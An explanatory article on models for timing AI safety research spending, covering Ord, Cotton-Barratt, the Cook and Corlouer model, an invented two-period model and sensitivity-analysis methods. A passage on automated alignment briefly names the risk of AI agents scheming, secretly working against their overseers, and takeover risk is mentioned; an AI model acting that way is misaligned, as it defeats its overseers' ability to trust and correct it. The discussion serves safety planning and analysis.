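# Handling uncertain inputs in models of when to do AI safety research

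## What a timing model decides and which inputs it lacks

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Its funders and research groups have limited money and labour, and many of them expect the gravest dangers to come from systems more advanced than today's, at an unknown date. They therefore have to decide how much money and labour to use now and how much to keep for later, when the dangerous systems will be closer and AI may do part of the research.

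A timing model is a mathematical model of when to do AI safety research. Its user supplies assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive, how much research a given effort produces and how far research lowers the risk. The model then gives a schedule of how much to spend or work in each period to make a good outcome as likely as possible. Solving the model takes some numerical skill, but choosing the assumptions is harder, because nobody knows these quantities well and different reasonable guesses can lead to opposite advice.

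### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The philosopher Toby Ord listed most of the considerations in July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

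However, Ord gave four reasons to use some labour early. The first is course setting, or finding out that the whole effort is heading the wrong way, which is more useful the sooner it happens. The second is self-improvement, which builds lasting skills or influence. The third is growth, where labour brings in more labour. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours later. The fourth, which he was least certain about, is serial depth. Some research proceeds in stages, each of which must finish before the next begins, so adding many people later cannot make up for a late start.

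Ord concluded that general-purpose work should come first and research on specific dangers later. He roughly estimated that specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or direction might have ten times the value. These estimates depend on forecasts from the time, which put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Ord also accepted that some specific research had to start early, to show whether the risk was credible and to give a movement a focus.

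Uncertainty about when AI will arrive changes the balance, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI arrives late, people who have not yet entered the field will have had time to work on its safety, but if it arrives early, only those already at work can help. Each extra unit of work adds less as the total grows, so a unit counts for more if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt concluded that early arrival therefore deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest, and that this strengthens the case for research on specific problems now.

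Cotton-Barratt then estimated how valuable work on AI that arrives soon (within 20 years) is relative to work on AI that arrives later (in 20 to 70 years). He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. The relative value is then the product of three ratios: how likely soon is compared with later, how well aimed today's work would be at the soon problem compared with the later one, and how many times as much work the later problem will eventually receive. The median guesses he collected from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the soon problem came out about three times as valuable.

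A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work tomorrow, so that both fields grow exponentially. Only the probabilities and the amounts of past work then matter, and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem by a factor of about 1.5. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses for every term gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Those are extremes, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion, and that the logarithm was "doing quite a bit of work".

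More recent writing puts the arrival date much nearer and considers that later labour may be AI labour, a point Ord touched on only in passing. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, researchers and policy specialists who can start at once probably do most good by aiming at the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders do better at the longer end, partly because a slower transition could leave a period in which money could buy almost unlimited numbers of human-level AI researchers.

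Whether those hired systems would do good safety work is also uncertain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers on the research needed to make the next generation safe. The plan requires that the first generation is not scheming (secretly working against its overseers), and its chance of success also depends on each increase in capability being small. A funder who saves money for AI labour is betting that both conditions will hold.

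The productivity of safety research is the central unknown in newer models as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a laboratory that promises to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to finish no more than 12 months behind an 18-month development plan. In the paper's example, the laboratory must halve its risk about 5.8 times. At the central guess for productivity, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even with all its computing power on safety. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as guessed, no plan can keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity in units of risk, yet a regulator would have to fix the rule beforehand. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that safety work using computing power diverted from customers should come early, because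 earlier knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. This result can also fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough as AI improves.

### A model with forty inputs

These models fix a few quantities and leave the rest out. The most fully specified model of spending over decades comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. The model has a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. It follows three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. With x for the yearly spending on research and y for the yearly spending on influence, money changes as

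dM/dt = r·M − x − y

Whatever the funder does not spend grows at the rate r. Cook's central guess was 20 percent a year at first, falling to 8.5 percent. The other two stocks follow

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λ·R

dI/dt = y^η′ · I^α′ · c(t) + λ′·I

The exponent η sets how fast returns diminish. At the central value of 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, which puts a funder who saves everything for one large effort at a disadvantage. The exponent α determines whether existing research makes further research cheaper or more expensive. A negative λ makes the stock of research or influence decay. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. The factor c(t) falls as competition increases, and Cook guesses that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent of the influence that it bought in 2015.

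Research and influence combine into preparedness S:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ weighs research against influence, and ρ sets how easily one can stand in for the other. The probability Q that all goes well, if AGI arrives at time t, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

Extra preparedness hardly helps on the flat left part of this curve, helps a great deal in the steep middle, and adds little on the right. The user chooses the constants l (the steepness) and S₀ (the position of the middle) to reflect how hard they think the problem is. Because the curve has this shape, a rich funder in the model should spend quickly to reach the steep part, while a poor one should save until the steep part is within reach.

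The funder chooses x and y over time to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−d·t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. Suppose that AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in a certain year, and that preparedness by then gives a 40 percent chance of success. That year contributes 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to the total, before discounting. The discount rate d covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At the central value of 2 percent, a success in 2100 counts for 21 percent of a success in 2022. (The published appendix prints Q without its reciprocal and gives the decay of influence two conflicting signs, but the simplified equations and the quoted half-life show what Cook and Corlouer meant.)

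The model can include a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows the arrival date and can still spend some of the remaining money. The model has about 40 inputs. Cook, who supplied their central values, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

With those values, Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Funders were then spending at most 3 percent. Cook and Corlouer also varied the inputs separately and, in a later addition, together. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, which its author calls a toy. That model gives 5 percent a year for the first decade if AGI is about ten years off.

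The equations are still usable, but the AGI forecast and funding estimate date from October 2022. Cook's reference forecast for AGI had a median of 2040. His estimate of $4 billion for AI risk was a share of a $32.3 billion total, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The 5 to 35 percent range is therefore out of date as advice for 2026.

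### Numbers, equations and values

Updating the figures would leave most of the uncertainty in place, because there is more than one kind. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing a model's numbers. For example, Cook thought 0.3 was likely for the return exponent η but could defend values well above or below it. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the equations are right. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical researchers, suggests trying a range of values to address parameter uncertainty and comparing models with different structures to address structural uncertainty.

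Cotton-Barratt's two verdicts differ because of structure. The Cook and Corlouer model has structural gaps that its makers acknowledge. It assumes that no outside group adds to the stock of research, which they expect to be its biggest weakness, especially for users who think AGI is far off. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. Better AI can speed up safety research in the model only through rough workarounds, such as generous returns during the fire alarm. Cook and Corlouer expected this last gap to matter little, but that is harder to accept now that hired AI labour is one of the main arguments for holding money back. Choosing the model's 40 numbers more carefully would not fix it. Health economists, who routinely test decision models, also have trouble with structure. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* describes standard techniques for uncertain parameters but finds the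 guidance on structure largely vague.

People also disagree about what counts as a good result. Cook and Corlouer let the user define "success", which could be survival, AI that shares human values, or the prevention of extreme suffering. The funder in their model places no value on money left over after AGI arrives or on outcomes between success and failure. Someone who also cares about malaria would object to giving leftover money no value, and no data could settle the objection. Gan avoids part of the problem by reporting catastrophe risk and lost customer services side by side, without converting one into the other.

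Uncertainty in both the numbers and the equations can be epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge, or aleatory, meaning it comes from chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Many inputs mix the two. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. Gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-run pattern from limited records, and longer records would improve the estimate. The arrival date of AGI seems to mix them too. Forecasters can learn more about the trend in capabilities, but accidents of funding, politics and discovery will still move the date by some years. The curve p(t) combines both kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't show a funder how much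 is epistemic and could therefore shrink while there is still money left to redirect.

The degree of uncertainty also matters. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) place it on a scale from full knowledge to total ignorance. Near full knowledge, statistics describe the uncertainty adequately. Further along, an analyst can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Beyond that, even the list has a weak basis. Walker and colleagues warn that analysts who consider only statistical uncertainty implicitly assume that the model's equations are reasonably good.

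*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. The choice of when to fund AI safety research can meet all three conditions. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decisions under deep uncertainty, adds that these decisions often unfold over time, with each step changing the system the next step acts on.

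A commenter on the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* questioned whether the idea is useful, arguing that a person who cannot do better than equal probabilities for n outcomes can simply use them and calculate expected value as usual. That is a fair point for one person making one choice, but the probabilities depend on how the person divides up the possibilities. Splitting the future into "AGI within ten years" and "later" gives early arrival a probability of one half, while splitting it into "within ten years", "ten to twenty" and "later" gives it one third. The difference matters only if it changes the best schedule, and in that case calculating expected value under each split doesn't show which split to use.

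Developers have to act before the disagreement over AI timelines is settled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes uncertain timelines as a core assumption and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place even if AGI came before 2030. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes argue more generally that long-term policy analysts should ask which actions today would serve well across many futures, rather than what the future will bring.

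When the numbers, equations and value judgments in a timing model are all uncertain, what should an analyst compute, and what can a funder conclude from the result? Running the model once on 40 best guesses gives an exact schedule but doesn't show whether that schedule would still hold if any of the guesses changed.

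## A small timing model for comparing the methods

A model with 40 inputs is hard to check by hand, so a much smaller one is better for comparing ways of handling uncertainty. The model below is invented, describes no real funder, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It has one decision and two uncertain inputs, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce its answers. The full Cook and Corlouer model needs a numerical solver, which sometimes stops at a schedule that is good but not the best. Cook and Corlouer show how to switch off most of their model's features until only three equations remain, for money, research and the chance of success, and the invented model is simpler still.

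### One budget and two periods

A funder has a fixed research budget, scaled to 1. The funder spends a fraction s now (the early share) and keeps the rest, 1 − s, for a later period in which AI systems help with the research. With a budget of $100 million, s = 0.2 means $20 million now and $80 million later.

With probability p, advanced AI arrives before the later period begins, and only the early work s counts. Otherwise, AI assistance lets each unit of saved budget produce as much work as m units do today, so the total is s + m(1 − s) units of effective work.

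Returns diminish. The value of the research is the square root of the effective work, so four times as much work is worth only twice as much. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

V = p√s + (1 − p)√(s + m(1 − s))

V is an index, not a probability of survival. If the funder uses the whole budget now (s = 1), V equals 1 whatever p and m are, so a V of 1.3 means 30 percent better than using it all now.

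The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a proposed research plan, draws a similar line between now and later. Its first phase ends roughly when AI makes AI research labour three times as fast. Before that point, AI systems are too weak to transform safety work. The real change would be more gradual than a jump from 1 to m. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a programme in which people hand over a larger fraction of the research to each new generation of agents.

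The input p is the probability that dangerous systems come before AI can do much for safety research, which is not quite the probability that AI comes soon. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, describes two possible worlds. In one, AI speeds up capability research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up first, and researchers have solved key safety problems by 2032. A funder who had saved money would do badly in the first world and well in the second. The post scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up, averaging 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. That points towards the first world, although the author spent only about a week on the forecast and warned that it is sensitive to the weights.

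The square root is also a choice, equivalent to a return exponent of 0.5. Cook's central value for research was 0.3, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. The comparison is loose, because Cook's exponent applies to each year's spending and feeds into a separate success curve. Gan also uses 0.5, but for how capability research responds to computing power. Because the square root makes the first unit of early work extremely valuable, the best early share is never exactly zero unless p is zero.

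Having only two periods is a severe simplification. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes how its author once cut some earlier models down to two decision dates, now and a century from now, so that they could be solved, and says the solutions revealed little about what to do in reality. Likewise, the best early share in the invented model is not advice, but it shows how the choice of method changes the answer.

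### Deriving the best early share

The first step is to collect the terms in s for the case where the later period takes place:

s + m(1 − s) = m − (m − 1)s

Moving one unit of budget from later to now therefore reduces effective work by m − 1 units in that case, but adds one unit if AI arrives early.

Suppose the funder raises s slightly. The expected gain from the early case is p / (2√s) for each unit moved, and the expected loss from the late case is (1 − p)(m − 1) / (2√(m − (m − 1)s)). As s rises, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, so V has a single peak. It lies where the two are equal:

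p / √s = (1 − p)(m − 1) / √(m − (m − 1)s)

Squaring both sides and multiplying out gives

p²(m − (m − 1)s) = (1 − p)²(m − 1)²s

Putting every term that contains s on the right gives

p²m = s(m − 1)[(1 − p)²(m − 1) + p²]

Dividing by whatever multiplies s gives the best early share, s*:

s* = p²m / ((m − 1)[(1 − p)²(m − 1) + p²])

The formula holds when m is greater than 1. If the result is above 1, the funder should use the whole budget now. This happens whenever m(1 − p) is below 1. A saved unit does m units of work with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so on average it does m(1 − p) units. If that is less than the one unit it would do today, saving has no advantage.

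The central inputs are p = 0.5 and m = 6. The numerator of the formula is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and the denominator is 5 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.25) = 7.5, so the best early share is 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.20. If AI arrives early, the research is worth √0.2 = 0.447. If it arrives late, the effective work is 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 5 units, worth √5 = 2.236. The average of the two values is 1.342.

At these inputs, a saved unit of the budget yields three units of work on average, yet the funder still uses a fifth of the budget now. Using that fifth now guards against early arrival and, because returns diminish, gives up little value later.

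### Four scenarios

Suppose the funder does not know p or m. The probability of early arrival, p, is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the multiplier, m, is either 2 or 10. The two values of each input are equally likely, and the inputs are independent, so there are four equally likely scenarios. The inputs average to their central values, 0.5 and 6.

| Scenario | p | m | Average work from a saved unit, m(1 − p) | Best early share | Value V |
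|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 1.166 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 0.01 | 2.539 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.054 |

In scenario A, AI probably arrives late and makes later work only twice as productive. The funder saves 88 percent of the budget and uses the rest as insurance.

Scenario B has the same odds of early arrival, but later work is ten times as productive, so the funder spends less than 1 percent of the budget today. It spends even that much only because the square root rises steeply near zero. The value in B is more than twice that in any other scenario. A mistake that loses the same fraction of the value therefore loses more in B than elsewhere, which affects any method that averages values across scenarios.

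In scenario C, AI probably arrives early and would not help much even if it arrived late. A saved unit does only 0.4 units of work on average, so the funder uses everything now (the uncapped formula gives 1.88).

AI probably arrives early in scenario D too, but work in the later period would be very productive if there were time for it. The funder uses 71 percent now and saves 29 percent. If AI arrives late, which has a one in five chance, the savings become 2.9 units of effective work.

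Comparing A with D shows why the funder needs to know both inputs. On average, a saved unit does a similar amount of work in both cases, 1.6 units in A and 2 in D, but the best early share is 0.12 in A and 0.71 in D. In A the savings will probably be useful, so the funder needs little insurance. In D they will probably be wasted, and the average is high only because of a large but unlikely gain. With diminishing returns, that gain is worth less than its size suggests.

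The ranges are invented but plausible. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world, so two careful people could reasonably hold 0.2 and 0.8. For m, another forum post, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, quotes an optimistic guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He imagines one year with AI that triples the speed of work and one with AI that raises it tenfold, with half the benefit lost to delays and other difficulties. He estimates a gain of about six additional effective years, which is an average multiplier of three or four over the two years, depending on whether the six include the years themselves. The post also suggests that it is often better to finish ten small projects in six months and then a big one in two more than to spend seven months on the big one now, which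 implies that the big project would go 3.5 times as fast later.

These figures measure speed, but m is work per unit of budget. If AI makes research ten times as fast but costs ten times as much to run, m stays at 1. Savings also earn interest. At 8.5 percent a year, Cook's long-run rate, they double in about eight and a half years, so a funder could reach m = 2 without AI.

Treating p and m as independent is also a simplification. If AI speeds up capability research well before safety research, p is probably high and m low, which would make scenario C more likely than one in four.

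### What to record before changing any input

Before varying a timing model's inputs, an analyst should write down the schedule it recommends, the value of that schedule, and the loss from following it when another would have been better. At the central inputs of the invented model, the recommended schedule is 0.20 and its value is 1.342. That value is useful mainly for comparison with simple alternatives, such as saving everything, which gives 1.225, or using everything now, which gives 1.000.

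Cook and Corlouer generally found the best schedule to be 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest. It beat a constant schedule, which spends 2 percent of capital a year on research and 2 percent on influence, by 39.3 percent with a median AGI date of 2030 and medium difficulty, but by only 1.55 percent with a median of 2050 and a hard problem. For a 2040 median and medium difficulty, their table gives a gain of 14.9 percent while their discussion gives around 30 percent, and they do not explain the difference.

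The loss shows how closely a funder needs to follow the recommendation. In the invented model at the central inputs, the best early share is 0.20, and choosing 0.10 or 0.30 instead loses less than 1 percent of the value. Saving everything loses 9 percent, and using everything now loses 25 percent. Because the peak is so flat, a change in the best share from 0.20 to 0.30 would hardly matter to a funder, even though the recommendation would rise by half.

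The loss can be much larger when the inputs are wrong. If the funder uses 0.20 now and scenario C is true, the value is 0.626 instead of a possible 1.000. Decision analysts call this shortfall regret. Gan measures it for a regulator who has to fix a rule for dividing computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, the regret from committing early to a constant rule was small, except where safety work also advanced AI capabilities.

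### What the model leaves out

The invented model leaves out field-building. Money for recruiting and training researchers is spent now but produces research later, so it is neither early research nor savings. Including it could change the answer a great deal. A comment on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adapts the post's spending model to labour. With 1 percent of the necessary labour in place, a 20 percent return on building capacity and a median AGI date of 2050, the adapted model puts all labour into building capacity until 2050. After that, about 30 percent of each decade's labour goes to research. The commenter was unsure whether the adaptation treated labour correctly.

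Early work can also make later AI labour more useful, but the invented model keeps m fixed. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks* sets out priorities for an imaginary AI developer, which include spending most safety resources on preparation until AI speeds up its software research more than threefold. Part of that preparation is getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* makes the point more generally. In an additive model, human and AI work add up, as s and m(1 − s) do here. In a multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, and their understanding limits how much of it they can use, so early human research would raise the output of everything that comes later. One commenter doubted that human understanding would be the limit for long, and thought it better to work on ways of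 overseeing AI systems so that developers could safely use stronger ones. That work would also raise m, so both views favour a larger early share than the invented model gives.

The funder in the model can turn savings into research as soon as the later period begins. But Forethought points out that delaying some work for long timelines has downsides, and that building a strong AI safety community in China, for example, would probably take a long time.

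The model also has no other funders. If others add 5 units of effective work, but only in the later period, the best early share at the central inputs rises from 0.20 to 0.37, because the later case already has plenty of work and the early case has none. Work by others in the early period would lower the best early share. Cook and Corlouer, whose model also leaves out other funders, say that a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule does not matter if there is a lot. They also tried adding a steady flow of new donors and doubted that it would change their recommendations much.

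Finally, the model leaves out influence over AI developers, which took roughly half of the spending in Cook and Corlouer's results. In one of their cases, where research was a poor substitute for influence, the best schedule began with fast spending even though the median AGI date was 2050. This omission therefore probably makes saving look better than it is. Influence might also delay AI's arrival, which would lower p, but the model holds p fixed. Cook and Corlouer also left out this delay, which they expected to be small if AGI was near, but they were less sure about longer timelines.

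## Varying the inputs one at a time, then together

At its central inputs, the invented model gives a best early share of 0.20. The quickest way to see how much this answer depends on the two guesses behind it is a one-at-a-time sweep, in which we change one guess, rerun the model, and restore that guess before changing the other. The sweep takes little work and is easy to follow, but it can give a wrong picture of which guesses matter.

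### How to run a sweep

An analyst first chooses which output to study. Most models have several, and an input that hardly affects one may have the largest effect on another, so *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) advises building the analysis around a specific question. For a timing model, the obvious output is the recommended schedule.

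The analyst then gives each input a central value, a low value and a high value. Low and high should mean the same thing for every input, such as the ends of a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Otherwise one input may look more important than another only because its range was defined more broadly. The analyst runs the model once with every input at its central value, then twice more for each input, at its low and high values, which makes 81 runs for 40 inputs.

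In the invented model, p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and m from 2 to 10. With m held at 6, raising p across its range increases the best early share from 0.01 to 0.91. With p held at 0.5, the best early share is 1 / (m − 1), so raising m across its range lowers the share from 1 to 0.11.

A tornado chart shows these results with one horizontal bar for each input, the longest at the top. Each bar runs from the output at the input's low value to the output at its high value. In the invented model, the bars for p and m are 0.90 and 0.89 long, so the two inputs look equally important.

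A sweep also gives switching values, the values of an input at which the advice changes. Suppose a funder only needs to know whether to use more or less than half of the budget now. With m at 6, the answer changes when p reaches 0.65. With p at 0.5, it changes when m falls to 3. Two colleagues who put p at 0.3 and 0.6 therefore don't need to agree on p, provided they both accept that m is 6.

### What the sweep leaves out

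The sweep of m holds p at 0.5, and at m = 2 the best policy is to use the whole budget now. If p is 0.2, as in scenario A, the best early share at m = 2 is only 0.12, and a funder who used everything now would lose 14 percent of the value. The sweep includes none of the four scenarios, because both inputs are away from their central values in all of them.

The equal bars are misleading too. To check them, an analyst can treat the four scenarios as equally likely and work out how much of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the best early share comes from each input. The four best shares are 0.12, 0.01, 1 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.46 and a variance of 0.169.

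The best share averages 0.06 in the two scenarios with p = 0.2 and 0.86 in the two with p = 0.8. The variance of these two averages is 0.157, which is 93 percent of the total variance. The averages for m = 2 and m = 10 are 0.56 and 0.36, and their variance is 0.010, or 6 percent of the total. The last 1 percent comes from the interaction between the inputs, meaning that the effect of m depends on p. Raising m from 2 to 10 lowers the best share by 0.11 when p is 0.2 and by 0.29 when p is 0.8.

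The input m looked important in the sweep because the sweep held p at 0.5, where raising m from 2 to 10 lowers the best share by 0.89. The funder should save most of the budget when p is low, whatever m is, and use most of it now when p is high.

These percentages hold only for the four scenarios. Adding the central values makes nine combinations, and if they are equally likely, p accounts for 66 percent of the variance, m for 19 percent and the interaction for 15 percent. If the output is the value V instead of the best share, the figures for the four scenarios are 42, 31 and 27 percent. So a variance share depends on the assumptions about the inputs as much as on the model. It also doesn't measure what a funder would gain by learning an input's value, which depends on what the funder would then do differently.

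### Sobol indices and Morris screening

Saltelli and colleagues call a method global if it moves the inputs together or repeats single moves from many starting points. The best-known global measures are Sobol indices, which extend the calculation above to any number of inputs. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

where y is the output and E[y | x_i] is its average when input x_i has a given value and all the others vary. The index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of x_i. In the four scenarios it is 0.93 for p and 0.06 for m. According to Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, the idea goes back to a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905, and the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced the full method in the early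 1990s.

The total index also counts every interaction in which the input takes part:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs except x_i]) / Var(y)

In the four scenarios, the total index is 0.94 for p and 0.07 for m. An input's first-order and total indices can be much further apart than they are here. If an input raises the output in some circumstances and lowers it in others, its first-order index can be close to zero while its total index is large. An analyst who simplifies a model by fixing some inputs should therefore choose only those with a small total index. The indices can be interpreted this way only when the inputs are independent, which may not be true of p and m.

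Computing the indices for a large model takes many runs. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 40 inputs would take more than a trillion. Random sampling takes far fewer. A common scheme uses N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more. With 40 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 42,000 runs, or about 12 hours at one second each. This would be practical for many models, but a timing model that needs a numerical solver for each run may take longer.

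Morris screening, which Max Morris published in 1991, takes fewer model runs. The analyst picks a random starting point and changes the inputs one at a time, leaving each at its new value and recording its effect, which is the change in output per unit change in the input. The analyst repeats this from other random starting points. With 10 starting points and 40 inputs, this takes 410 runs. For each input, the average size of the effects shows how much the input matters, and their spread shows whether its effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

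A rough version for the invented model needs only three values of the input held fixed. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the best share by 0.88 when m is 2, by 0.90 when m is 6 and by 0.70 when m is 10, an average of 0.83. Raising m from 2 to 10 changes it by 0.11 when p is 0.2, by 0.89 when p is 0.5 and by 0.29 when p is 0.8, an average of 0.43. p now ranks well ahead of m, and the wide spread for m shows that the result at p = 0.5 does not hold elsewhere. Each step still moves a single input, so a modeller who already runs sweeps can add this test with little extra work. It ranks the inputs but doesn't divide up the variance, so it is most useful for reducing 40 inputs to the handful worth analysing with Sobol indices.

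### How much a sweep covers, and how often modellers rely on one

A one-at-a-time sweep covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. With three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with the central values in the middle. Moving one input from there to its limit reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. All the points of a sweep therefore lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which takes up about half of the cube's volume.

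With ten inputs, the matching sphere takes up 0.25 percent of the space. With 40 inputs, as in the Cook and Corlouer model, it takes up a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. A sweep explores even less than the sphere, because its points all lie on a few lines through the centre.

The volume alone does not show that a sweep is wrong. In a linear model, each input adds a fixed amount per unit whatever the values of the others, so a few points near the centre are enough to work out the output anywhere in the cube. The proof also counts every part of the cube equally, although an analyst may think the corners much less likely than the centre. A sweep can also be wrong when the volume is large. In the invented model, which has only two inputs, the sweep misjudged m even though the circle that fits in the square covers 79 percent of it.

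A sweep can fail because of curvature or interaction between inputs, and both are more likely when there are many inputs. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a plain-language summary for the university research magazine UABDivulga, Andrea Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a certain combination of inputs. A chemist who changed one input at a time would miss it. Tarantola and colleagues make a similar point about operations research, which looks for the best way to allocate resources. Changing two inputs together may change the best allocation even when changing either one alone does not.

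Modellers still commonly vary one input at a time. In a 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues examined 280 highly cited journal articles on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, published from 2012 to 2017 across 19 subject areas. They found that 34 percent varied one input at a time, 41 percent used global methods, and 25 percent had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The model was clearly linear in only 7 percent of the papers and clearly nonlinear in 61 percent. In economics and finance, the subject area closest to timing models, eight of the 18 papers varied one input at a time and five used global methods.

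The review gives other totals that are harder to interpret. Its abstract puts the failing papers at 42 percent, which seems to exclude those with an unclear method, since the review's 2017 preprint reports 42 percent one-at-a-time and 58 percent global. The conclusion says that up to 65 percent of the papers used inadequate methods, which is more than the one-at-a-time and unclear papers combined. It also gives a generous lower estimate of just over 20 percent, which assumes that every model of unclear form was linear. The 34 percent is the safest figure because it comes directly from reading the papers.

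Keyword counts make the practice look worse. UABDivulga gives 96 percent for 2014, and Tarantola and colleagues found that global methods still appeared in only about a fifth of publications. Saltelli and colleagues explain that keyword searches miss simple global methods, such as plotting the output against each input after random sampling, because papers often use them without naming them.

### Cook and Corlouer's sweeps

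Cook and Corlouer ran sweeps on seven features of their model. They showed most of the results as charts of the best spending schedule and described the main effect of each change.

| Feature | Values tried | Effect on the best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.5, 2 and 5 percent a year | A higher rate means faster spending now |
| Growth of unspent money | 5 percent; 10 falling to 5 percent; 20 falling to 8.5 percent | Slower growth means slower spending |
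| Starting money | A tenth, one and ten times $4 billion | More money means much faster spending |
| Return exponents for research and influence | 0.15 and 0.1; 0.3 and 0.2; 0.45 and 0.3 | Higher exponents mean faster spending |
| Effect of existing research on new research (α) | −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | Both −0.5 and 0.5 mean faster spending than 0 |
| Fire alarm | None; 10 percent of the money in six months; 20 percent in a year | An alarm means faster spending beforehand |
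| How easily influence can replace research (ρ) | −10, 0.001, 0.3 and 1 | Poor substitutes mean fast spending to gain influence; perfect substitutes put nearly all the money into research |

The sweeps support the main conclusion in one important respect, because even with slow growth, the best schedule spent faster than the money grew and faster than funders were spending at the time. Starting with ten times as much money roughly doubles the model's measure of success, from 0.317 to 0.668, while starting with a tenth as much cuts it to 0.092.

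The result for α shows why an analyst should try more than the two ends of a range. It is unsurprising that faster spending is best when existing research makes new research cheaper, but Cook and Corlouer had not yet explained why it is also best when existing research makes new research more expensive. Both ends of α's bar on a tornado chart would lie on the same side of the central result, so an analyst who compared only the two ends with each other might conclude that α hardly matters.

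The sweeps cannot rank the features by importance, because the values tried do not cover comparable parts of Cook's ranges. The discount rates match his 90 percent range exactly. The values of α run from −0.5 to 0.5, although his range runs from −1.5 to 1. The growth rates are all at or below the central guess, although he thought 40 percent a year was possible. The amounts of starting money extend far beyond his range in both directions.

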